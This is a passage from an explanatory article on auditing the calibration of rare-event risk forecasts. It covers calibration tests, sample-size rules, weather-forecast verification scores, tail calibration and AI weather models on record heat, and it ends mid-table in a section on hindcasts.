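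Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases and either of two corrected estimators of calibration error. One subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin, and the other uses as many bins as it can while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted classifier, since the usual estimate depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), even with the best number of bins, the bound on the bias shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. With ten events, an auditor learns more from the observed-to-expected ratio and its interval than from an estimate of calibration error.

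### Testing the level, the slope and the groups

When forecasts differ from case to case, an auditor can choose among several tests. Each checks something different, and broader tests need more events.

The narrowest calibration test compares the total number of events with the sum of the forecasts. It works even if every forecast is the same, but it misses errors that cancel across cases.

A likelihood-ratio test, often called Cox's test, checks the calibration intercept and slope together. The auditor computes the probability of the outcomes under the advisor's stated probabilities, then under the best-fitting intercept and slope. If the advisor is calibrated, twice the logarithm of the second divided by the first follows, in large samples, a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each fitted number. If an advisor says 1% to everyone, the auditor cannot estimate a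 slope and can test only the level.

Grouped tests look for any pattern of error. In the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the auditor sorts cases by forecast, usually into ten groups of equal size, and adds up

(observed − expected)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

over the groups, where n is the size of a group and p its average forecast. When the model's developers did not use the audit data, the reference is a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. The approximation needs several expected events in each group. With ten events in ten groups, one group that happened to have five events instead of one would contribute 16 of the 18.3 needed for an alarm.

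Advisor B, one of the four imaginary advisors in the table, forecasts twice the true risk in every case. Its forecasts for 1,000 cases added up to 20 events, but 10 occurred. The tests give different results on this record.

| Test of advisor B | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count, exact, two-sided | 10 events against 20 | none | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio, level only | 6.31 | 1 | 0.012 |
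| Likelihood ratio, level and slope | 6.31 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, two groups | 5.17 | 2 | 0.075 |

Advisor B's probabilities are wrong almost entirely in their overall level, so allowing for a wrong slope adds nothing to the test statistic and raises the p-value. The chi-squared approximation is also rough with ten events, as the gap between 0.012 and 0.02 shows. Because the p-value depends on the test, the audit plan should name the test to be used.

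With more events, the broader tests become worthwhile. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared 11 tests in simulations with known true risks, on validation sets with about 50 or more expected events. When forecasts differed from the true risks by an average of one percentage point, Cox's test detected the error about 40% of the time and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test 35%. When the average difference was five points, Cox's test detected it 98% of the time, compared with 66% for a test of the total alone.

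The result of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test also depends on the number of groups. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) shows this on a model of hospital readmission among patients with diabetes. On the 34,993 patients used to build the model, the test rejected calibration with ten groups (p = 0.041) but not with any larger number of groups tested. Ebrahim proposes a grouped test, EDGE, that avoids this dependence. In simulated validations on new data, EDGE had a power of 0.415, compared with 0.410 for Cox's test and 0.335 for Hosmer–Lemeshow.

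Data errors can matter as much as the choice of test. When Ebrahim gave ten records in 1,000 a covariate with the wrong sign and size, Cox's test rejected a correct model 15.8% of the time instead of 5%, while the Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected it less than 10% of the time. If a dataset has only ten events, the auditor can and should check each one by hand.

### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

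A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible default rates, and updates it with the outcomes. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, ten defaults among 1,000 borrowers give a 95% interval from 0.55% to 1.83% and a probability of about 1% that the true rate exceeds 2%. Unlike a p-value, that probability can be used directly in the bank's decision.

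When events are few, a Bayesian upper limit depends noticeably on the prior. After 1,000 cases with no event, a flat prior gives an upper 95% limit of 0.30%. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.19% because it puts more weight on rates near zero. It is a standard choice and underlies a common test of default probabilities. Both priors are defensible, so the auditor should fix one in the audit plan and also report the result under at least one alternative.

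Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, compute the probability that a whole set of forecasts is calibrated. They compare a model with no correction to one with a free intercept and slope, give the two equal prior probability, and penalise the second for its two extra parameters. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so it can favour the uncorrected model too strongly when events are rare. Applied to advisor B, the formula gives a 98% probability of calibration, although the advisor expected twice as many events as occurred and Cox's test rejects calibration. If the penalty counted the 10 events instead of the 1,000 cases, the probability would be 30%. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and 1,000 cases with only ten events are not a large sample for this purpose. An interval for the default rate is safer here than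 a probability of calibration.

### Sample-size rules from clinical research

Researchers long used round numbers as minimum sample sizes for validating clinical models. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples from a large data set and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar recommendation of 100 events and 100 non-events, preferably over 250 of each. If an advisor predicts a 1% risk and is well calibrated, an audit would need about 10,000 cases to observe 100 events.

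Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point but object that precision also depends on the model and the setting, in particular on how widely the forecasts spread. In their method, the researcher chooses an acceptable width for the confidence interval of each measure, such as the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the calibration slope and the AUROC. The researcher then calculates the sample each one needs and takes the largest. For the O/E ratio, the formula is short:

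standard error of ln(O/E) = √((1 − φ)/(N × φ))

where φ is the frequency of the outcome. N × φ is the expected number of events, so for rare outcomes the standard error is close to one over the square root of that number. With ten expected defaults it is 0.31, and if exactly ten occur, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.85.

Estimating the calibration slope usually takes more events than estimating the O/E ratio. Riley and colleagues considered a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19, which affects 43% of them. To meet their precision targets, they needed 423 patients for the O/E ratio and 949 patients, with 408 events, for the slope. They also simulated the calibration curves that a study might produce if the model were perfectly calibrated. With 949 patients, the curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at most levels of risk. With the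 233 patients implied by the 100-event rule, they differed by 20 to 25 points. The slope would have required even more patients if the forecasts had covered a narrower range, as they do for an advisor whose forecasts all lie near 1%.

Even the O/E ratio requires many cases when outcomes are rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 study of ovarian cancer surgery, used the method to calculate sample sizes for a target interval width of 0.2. The required sample was 1,538 patients for a complication that affects 20% of them and 18,839 for a death rate of 2%, or 308 and 377 events. The same target for the bank's 1% borrowers would take about 38,000 loans, or about 38 years of lending at 1,000 new borrowers a year.

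The bank may not need that much precision. For borrowers at a stated 1%, it could tolerate a ratio of up to 2, and if the audit found a ratio of exactly 1, eight events would put the upper limit below 2. For borrowers at a stated 1.9%, it could tolerate a ratio of only up to 1.05, which by the same calculation would require about 1,400 events from 75,000 loans. An auditor should use the decision at stake to determine how many events are needed. No practical audit will settle whether 1.9% borrowers are above or below the bank's 2% threshold, so the bank might review them all or accept the risk.

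Work from 2025 and 2026 extends Riley's method. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which Riley co-authored, points out that the method requires researchers to assume the performance they want to measure. It replaces each fixed assumption with a distribution, so researchers can choose a sample size that has a 90% chance of reaching the target precision, instead of one that reaches it on average. The paper also calculates how much better decisions would become with more data. In its covid-19 example, choosing the sample size this way required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) adds measures that depend on a decision threshold.

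*From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) warns that designs built on standard errors of this kind can be unstable when outcomes are rare, and sets a minimum of five to ten expected events per estimated parameter. The bank's 1,000 borrowers at 1% give ten expected events, just enough for one parameter, while the 1,000 cases at 0.1% give only one.

Studies differ in how they decide how many events they need. *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* (2026) used Riley's calculation. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain* (2026) still used the rule of 100 events and 100 non-events.

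### Reporting an audit that was too small

Many audits of rare outcomes will have too few events to meet any of these targets, and a finding of "no significant miscalibration" is then almost no evidence of good calibration. Auditors should report the smallest miscalibration that the audit had a good chance, conventionally 80%, of detecting. They can calculate this in advance from the planned test and the expected number of events.

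| Cases and stated risk | Lowest true risk detected at least 80% of the time | Multiple of the stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 0.1% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 at 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 5,000 at 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 at 1% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

If an advisor states a 1% risk for each of 1,000 cases, an audit can reliably detect overstatement only if the true rate is about 0.3% or lower.

The report needs both the audit's power, which describes its design, and the confidence interval, which describes its results. Recalculating power from the observed default rate adds nothing, because the result only restates the p-value. When the data set already exists, Riley and colleagues suggest calculating the expected width of the confidence intervals before paying for the data or starting work.

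Good point estimates of calibration can hide how uncertain a model's risk estimates are. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a rare-event model with a calibration intercept of −0.008 and a slope of 0.965 on later data, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. But the study's procedure for certifying referral decisions never reached its stopping point, because the risk estimates remained too uncertain.

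Suppose 13 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers default. The auditor could write: "We expected 10 defaults and observed 13, a ratio of 1.3. The 95% interval for the default rate is 0.7% to 2.2%. This audit had an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 1.9% and a 43% chance of detecting 1.5%. The interval includes the 2% threshold, so the bank should continue collecting outcomes."

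## How weather forecasters verify forecasts of rare events

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike in parts of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. He was right in 2,708 of them, or 96.6%.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
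| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Critics noticed within months that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) retells the episode and points out that Finley still had real skill. If he had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected about two to come true, but 28 did. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are right, hides this skill because days without tornadoes make up nearly all of the count. In the same way, a bank that expects every borrower to repay is 99% accurate if 1% default.

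### Scores that fade as events become rarer

Meteorologists have proposed many replacements for accuracy. Most of them start from two rates:

hit rate H = events forecast / all events

false-alarm rate F = false alarms / all non-events

Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 55%, and his false-alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%.

These rates also drift towards trivial values as events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, took 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland and raised the amount of rain that counted as an event. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero, while the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a warning before an event by the odds of a warning before a non-event, grew towards infinity. Any score built in a simple way from hits, misses and false alarms has this problem, because all three dwindle at different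 speeds.

For example, an imaginary forecaster issues exactly as many warnings as there are events. They catch 63% of events that happen one time in ten, and lose 37% of their current hit rate each time the event becomes ten times rarer.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | H − F | Odds ratio | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.6% | 63% | 4.1% | 0.59 | 40 | 0.75 |
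| 1% | 98.8% | 40% | 0.61% | 0.39 | 108 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 25% | 0.07% | 0.25 | 447 | 0.68 |

Going down the table, accuracy and the odds ratio suggest that the forecaster is improving, while H − F suggests the opposite. The last column barely moves. It holds the extremal dependence index (EDI) that Ferro and Stephenson proposed:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

The index uses logarithms to compare how fast the two rates shrink instead of how large they are. Random warnings have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their EDI is 0. The maximum is 1. For this forecaster the index settles at two-thirds, about the value Ferro and Stephenson found for heavy rain at Eskdalemuir. They also offer a symmetric version, SEDI, which adds matching terms in 1 − F and 1 − H and stays the same if an analyst swaps the labels "event" and "non-event".

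The EDI depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a stormy year does not change it unless the forecasting changes too. An older index, the extreme dependency score, also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs. In Ferro and Stephenson's example, the base rate rises from 10% to 30% while the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The older score drops from 0.59 to 0.34, and the EDI stays at 0.67. A forecaster could also get a perfect score on the older index by forecasting the event every time.

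Before computing the EDI, the analyst has to recalibrate the forecasts by moving the warning threshold until the number of warnings equals the number of events. Otherwise the index can still drift as events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson advise reporting the original bias separately. At Eskdalemuir, the model forecast light rain about 20% more often than it fell, and rain above 4 mm about 10% less often.

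This requirement rules out the EDI as a test of calibration. The analyst first removes any error in the overall number of warnings, so the EDI measures how closely the warnings track events, which makes it similar to the AUROC. Advisors B and C would get the same EDI, although B doubles every risk.

### The case for a single skill score

Ebert and Milne argue that forecasters of avalanches, tornadoes and landslides should all use one measure, the Peirce skill score of 1884, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (H − F). Finley's tornado forecasts scored 0.52.

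Forecasters want to score forecasts against what happened, without giving credit for lucky hits. The numbers of events and non-events should be the fixed standard, because a forecaster cannot fairly blame a poor score on too few tornadoes. The Peirce score divides by those numbers, whereas the share of warnings that come true, which many services report, divides by the number of warnings.

Their last requirement is that a score penalize a missed disaster more than a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits, 500 correct all-clears and 6 errors. One makes 5 false alarms and 1 miss, for a Peirce score of 0.82. The other makes 1 false alarm and 5 misses, for a score of 0.50. Both have an accuracy of 98.8% and a Heidke score, a popular alternative that also corrects for chance, of 0.62. The comparison is imperfect because the first forecaster faced six events and the second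 ten, but the scores do differ in how they treat errors.

The choice of score affects which warnings people receive. One method of avalanche forecasting finds the past days most similar to the forecast day and issues a warning if at least k of them had avalanches. On Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. On Scottish data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. An analyst who maximised accuracy on the Swiss data would set k so high that the method never issued a warning.

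The argument against accuracy is persuasive, but the case for using one score everywhere is weaker. Ebert and Milne's survey of scores leaves out the extremal dependence indices, and the Peirce score falls towards zero in the table above. The Peirce score also fixes the relative weight of misses and false alarms, whatever the user's needs. In Finley's data one miss counts as much as 54 false alarms, because there were 54 non-events for each tornado. A forecaster gets the highest score by warning whenever the probability is above the base rate. A bank with a 1% default rate would therefore review every borrower whose probability of default is above 1%, although the costs of a review and a default put the threshold at 2%. A user who knows the costs should use them to weight the errors.

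Neither index measures calibration. If the bank's advisor gives every borrower a 1% chance of default, the bank reviews either nobody or everybody, depending on its threshold. The Peirce score is 0 in both cases, even if exactly 1% of borrowers default.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to examine forecasts after a disaster. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that judging forecasts only on such cases is unsound, because if nobody checks the forecasts made before ordinary days, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster.

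Suppose one advisor gives each of the bank's 1,000 borrowers a 1% chance of default, another gives each of them 50%, and ten default. Over all the borrowers, the first advisor's Brier score is 0.0099 and the second's is 0.25, which is far worse. But if the bank reviews only the ten defaults, the first advisor scores 0.98 and the second 0.25, so the second looks much better.

Lerch and colleagues show the same reversal for forecasts of quantities. In their simulation, each outcome comes from a bell curve whose centre varies from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knows the centre and forecasts it. An "extremist" also knows the centre but adds 2.5 to every forecast, a large error when most outcomes lie between −2 and 2.

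| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The perfect forecaster loses on the largest outcomes because they were large partly by luck, which no honest forecast could include. When outcomes are so predictable that the forecast's centre accounts for nearly all their variation, the perfect forecaster wins on the extreme cases too. Rare defaults and illnesses are usually hard to predict, so an auditor should expect the problem there.

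The bias also appears when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its forecast was good. Even a calibrated forecast will seem too low on days selected for high demand. Selecting cases by their forecast avoids this bias. A bank can check what happened to everyone to whom the advisor gave a default risk above 5%, but it learns little about calibration from the forecasts for everyone who defaulted.

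### Threshold-weighted scores and their limit

Forecasters who care most about extremes can give them extra weight without discarding the ordinary days. The method starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a forecast of an amount, such as millimetres of rain. Let p(z) be the forecast probability that the amount exceeds z, and let o(z) be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

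CRPS = ∫ (p(z) − o(z))² dz

This is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold z. The threshold-weighted version includes a weight w(z) that the analyst chooses in advance:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) × (p(z) − o(z))² dz

If the weight w(z) is 1 above 20 mm and 0 below it, only the probabilities for more than 20 mm of rain affect the score. Dry days still count, so predicting a deluge every day worsens a forecaster's score on each dry day. With weight only on the largest 5% of values, the perfect forecaster in the simulation scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, so the perfect forecaster again has the better (lower) score.

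But weighting adds no information about extremes. A third forecaster in the simulation ignores the centre and gives the same overall distribution every time. This forecaster is clearly worse than the perfect one on the ordinary CRPS, 0.57 against 0.46, but almost level with it on the weighted score, 0.019 against 0.018. Lerch and colleagues also tested how often each score distinguished a correct distribution from one with heavier tails, in samples with about five tail observations. Far out in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score had much more power than the weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why. If one of two candidate distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares the likelihood of all the data under each, and a weighted score leaves out part of that comparison.

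Proper scoring rules can also fail to detect errors in the far tail of a forecast. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under every proper scoring rule, forecasts with arbitrarily large tail errors can get an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution.

A forecast can greatly overstate the chance of an extreme event with almost no effect on its expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Suppose an insurer's claims average €1 million and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a claim exceeds €20 million is about two in a billion. A forecaster mixes 99.9% of that distribution with 0.1% of a much heavier-tailed one, a generalised Pareto distribution with shape 0.5 and the same scale. The mixture puts the chance at about eight in a million, 4,000 times too high. But none of its probabilities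 is off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and its expected CRPS is worse by about one part in nine million, which is too small a gap to detect with any realistic number of claims.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that combining several scores does not help. The warning also applies to machine learning. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites this result as one limitation of using proper scores to evaluate general-purpose models for tables of data, and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

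### Tail calibration, step by step

Allen and colleagues test the tail of a forecast distribution directly. Their method needs a forecast of the whole distribution and a high threshold, such as 10 mm of rain in a day. It separately tests how often the threshold is exceeded and by how much.

The analyst begins with the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / Σ pᵢ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is forecast i's probability that the outcome exceeds t. The expression is the observed-to-expected ratio for outcomes above t, so a value above 1 means that the forecasts understated the chance of an extreme.

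The next step is to work out what each forecast implied about the size of an extreme, given that one occurred. This is the excess distribution. If a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 10 mm and a 4% chance of more than 15 mm, then it implied a 40% chance that a fall above 10 mm would also exceed 15 mm. In general,

probability of exceeding t + x, given more than t = pᵢ(t + x) / pᵢ(t)

The severity check compares these implied sizes with the real ones. For each outcome yᵢ above the threshold, the analyst computes

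zᵢ = 1 − pᵢ(yᵢ) / pᵢ(t)

If 15 mm falls in the example, z is 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6, so the forecast gave a 60% chance that the rain, if extreme, would be lighter than this. Over many extremes, the z values of a calibrated forecaster spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the real extremes were worse than forecast and the forecast tails are too light. Each forecast has its own pᵢ, so the check works even when forecasts differ greatly from day to day.

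A single plot can show both parts. For each u between 0 and 1, the analyst divides the number of extremes with z at or below u by the sum of the exceedance probabilities. This ratio should be close to u for every u. The analyst then repeats the calculation at higher thresholds, because the definition is about the limit as t approaches the most extreme possible values.

A forecaster can pass either check alone and still be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster doubles every probability above 10 mm, so that the chance of exceeding 10 mm goes from 10% to 20% and the chance of exceeding 15 mm goes from 4% to 8%. The implied chance that rain above 10 mm also exceeds 15 mm is still 40%, so the forecaster passes the severity check, but the occurrence ratio is 0.5. Now suppose some days are calm and others stormy, and a forecaster issues calm and stormy forecasts in the right proportions but on random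 days. The average chance of heavy rain is right, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But most heavy rain falls on stormy days, and many of those days had a calm forecast that made such amounts seem nearly impossible, so the z values pile up near 1.

Allen and colleagues applied the method to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs its physics-based model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions. Allen and colleagues compared the raw ensemble of 51 runs with a smoothed version and with two statistical corrections. One correction assumed a logistic distribution, and the other assumed a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians designed for extremes.

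| Forecast | Calibration overall | Calibration for heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | poor: too narrow, and too wet on average | very poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | worse than raw | better than raw |
| Logistic correction | good | poor: tails too light |
| GEV correction | good | good |

The logistic correction passed the usual calibration checks, and its average CRPS was about 1% better than the GEV correction's. An analyst who relied on those results would have chosen the logistic correction, even though its forecasts were unreliable in heavy rain.

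The formal tests support the GEV correction, but not fully. At 10 mm and 15 mm, every other method failed the checks of both occurrence and severity, with p-values near zero. For the GEV forecasts, the p-values at these two thresholds were 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence and 0.01 and 0.83 for severity. The tests treat all forecasts as independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the evidence against every method is weaker than the p-values suggest.

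Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't require any knowledge specific to tomorrow's weather. A forecaster can achieve it by issuing the long-run distribution of rain every day. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of days defined by information available at the time, as an auditor would with groups of borrowers. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) changes the loss function used to train three kinds of statistical correction, including two based on neural networks, to improve their forecasts of extremes.

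### Reliability diagrams with thin bins

An advisor that gives a single probability for each case has no excess distribution to test, so its auditor must go back to the reliability diagram, whose bins are nearly empty. Forecasters have two ways to make such a diagram less misleading.

Consistency bars show how far a point could stray from the diagonal by chance. The analyst assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, uses them to simulate the outcomes many times, and records the event frequency in each bin. The bar covers the middle 95% of those frequencies. A real point inside its bar is compatible with calibration, and one outside it needs an explanation. With ten bins, though, the chance that at least one point falls outside by luck can be as high as 40%.

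For a bin of 100 borrowers at 1%, the bar runs from 0% to 3%, so the advisor could be understating the risk by half without the diagram showing it. Wider bins make such errors easier to detect. Advisor B predicted 18 events among its 500 higher-risk cases, where the bar runs from 10 to about 27. Only 9 occurred, so the point lies just outside the bar. In the lower-risk half, B predicted 2 events and 1 occurred, well within the bar of 0 to 5. This calculation assumes independent outcomes, so the bars are too short when events come in clusters.

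Monotone regression removes the choice of bins. It assumes only that cases with higher stated probabilities have at least as high a true risk. The analyst sorts the cases by forecast and computes the event frequency at each stated probability. Wherever a frequency is higher than the next one up, the analyst merges the two groups, and repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Suppose the bank's advisor uses five different probabilities, for 200 borrowers each, and ten borrowers default:

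| Stated probability | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Observed frequency | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Frequency after merging | 0% | 0.75% | 0.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% |

The data determine the bins, so two auditors with the same record will draw the same diagram. The merged curve still reflects chance variation, so even a calibrated advisor's curve will rarely lie exactly on the diagonal. The curve therefore needs a consistency band, which the analyst can simulate the same way as the bars. If the advisor gives everyone a probability of 1%, the diagram is still a single dot, with a bar from 0.4% to 1.7%.

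### AI weather models on record-breaking heat

AI weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving the equations of physics, and they now often forecast better on average than physics-based models. Researchers have disputed whether they can forecast extremes beyond anything in their training data. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model worldwide and concluded that AI models underestimated how often temperatures broke records and by how much.

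The models in that comparison mostly gave one value per forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, which pushes the output towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 34°C, the average is 34.6°C, and a model that forecasts the average will almost never predict a record. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) also describes models trained this way as tending to smooth out the tails.

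Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, instead tested AI models that produce a full range of possible outcomes. They compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext2 with the ECMWF ensemble, both raw and statistically corrected, on temperatures over land in 2022. They defined a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

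| Model | Improvement in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | Occurrence ratio for records | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | baseline | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records occurred 48% more often than the raw ECMWF forecasts implied, while the two AI models were nearly calibrated. The AI models also did well on the severity checks. In the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was above every member of the ECMWF ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

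The forecaster's dilemma accounts for part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. ECMWF's single high-resolution run had a much smaller error on record-breaking days than the average of ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues point out that testing only on record-breaking days favours any forecast that does not shrink towards the average. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by measuring potential accuracy. On that measure, GraphCast, an AI model that gives single values, beat the high-resolution run for every variable, type of record and lead time. However, potential accuracy measures the information in a forecast, and a user who takes the raw output at face value will still see too few extremes.

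The result also depends on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so forecasters use gridded reconstructions that blend observations with a weather model. One reconstruction contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 and another 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against the second, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI models for records 72 hours ahead. When Wessel and colleagues used data from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI models again scored better, by 7% and 10% at 72 hours. However, about half of all records at the stations exceeded every AI ensemble member's forecast.

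This is good evidence that probabilistic AI models can be calibrated for record heat. But it covers one year and one variable, and hundreds of thousands of record cases can come from far fewer heatwaves. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to tropical cyclones and extreme rain, which may have too few events to test.

### What other auditors can borrow

Some of these lessons apply to any advisor. A bank or hospital should not judge its advisor by accuracy, or by reviewing only the defaults or deaths. It can easily add consistency bars to its reliability diagrams. It should also have a second source confirm the outcomes because, as the dispute over heat records shows, the ranking of advisors can depend on which of two reasonable records is used.

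The severity check is useful where an advisor forecasts an amount, such as the loss on a loan or the size of an insurance claim. A bank could also use days overdue as a measure of severity, like millimetres of rain, and test the advisor at 30, 60 and 90 days if it gives a probability for each. Milder events are more common and arrive sooner, but they are only indirect evidence about severe ones. For example, the logistic correction was well calibrated for rain in general but failed for heavy rain.

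Auditors of AI advisors often have far fewer outcomes to work with than weather forecasters do. Allen and colleagues could check each forecast after a day, and two years of data from 112 stations included roughly 400 rainfalls above 15 mm. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a year at a 1% risk would need 40 years to see 400 defaults. Weather services have the same shortage with seasonal forecasts, which they test on past years. Hospitals have a further problem that waiting for more outcomes will not solve, because their predictions can change what happens to patients, whereas a forecast of rain does not change whether it rains.

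## Testing on past cases when the lead time is long

A seasonal forecaster can check winter forecasts against only one winter a year, and the model may be replaced after a few years. ECMWF launched its first seasonal system in 1997 and introduced replacements in 2001, 2007 and 2011 (Weisheimer and Palmer, *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, 2014). Forecasters therefore test the current model with hindcasts, which are forecasts made now for past dates using only the information available then. A bank can do the same when its AI advisor changes version before outcomes arrive, but if the advisor is a language model, its training data may already include the outcomes of the past cases.

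### Making a sample out of the past

Weisheimer and Palmer used hindcasts from ECMWF's fourth system for every year from 1981 to 2010. Each hindcast had 51 runs, and the forecast probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens. If 34 of the 51 runs predict a summer in the warmest third of the record, the probability is 67%.

Forecasters need hindcasts to interpret even a single forecast, because a seasonal model drifts away from the real climate as it runs. ECMWF's *Seasonal forecasts and the Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S)* gives an example of a model that is too cold, and increasingly so at longer lead times. Forecasters correct for this drift by comparing each forecast with the model's own average over the hindcast years. Weisheimer and Palmer left the year being forecast out of that average, so that no forecast benefited from its own outcome.

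The correction limits what the test can show. Weisheimer and Palmer defined "warm" as the warmest third of the model's years for the forecasts and the warmest third of the real years for the outcomes. This makes the overall frequency of warm years the same in both, so the test can only show whether the probabilities are too extreme or too close to one third. A bank auditor who first adjusts the average forecast to match the outcomes can't then use those outcomes to check whether a forecast of 1% should be 2%.

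The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* shows how to draw a reliability diagram from only a few years of forecasts. Its illustrative example uses 16 years of forecasts for North America, and the event is a season with a temperature in the top fifth of the usual range. Any one place would have about three such seasons in 16 years, so the diagram pools every grid point on the continent. When the forecasts give the event a 65% chance, it happens about 55% of the time. The Met Office suggests using such gaps to make approximate corrections to new forecasts.

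Pooling places that differ can make a forecaster look more skilful than it is, as *Forecast verification* warns. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another, and a forecaster gives each town its own base rate every day. The forecaster cannot tell a wet day from a dry one in either town, yet the pooled AUROC is 0.74. Defining the event separately for each place, as the warmest third or the top fifth, avoids the problem. A bank that pools farm loans and shop loans can avoid it by also reporting the AUROC within each group.

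### How many independent cases

Thirty seasons contain about ten in the warmest third. Pooling 1,000 neighbouring grid cells gives 30,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but a warm summer in one cell is usually a warm summer next door. If the forecast errors of any two cells in the same season have an average correlation of c, then m cells carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent cells. The table applies this to 1,000 cells over 30 seasons, for a forecast of one third.

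| Correlation between cells | Independent cases per season | Independent cases in 30 seasons | 95% margin of error |
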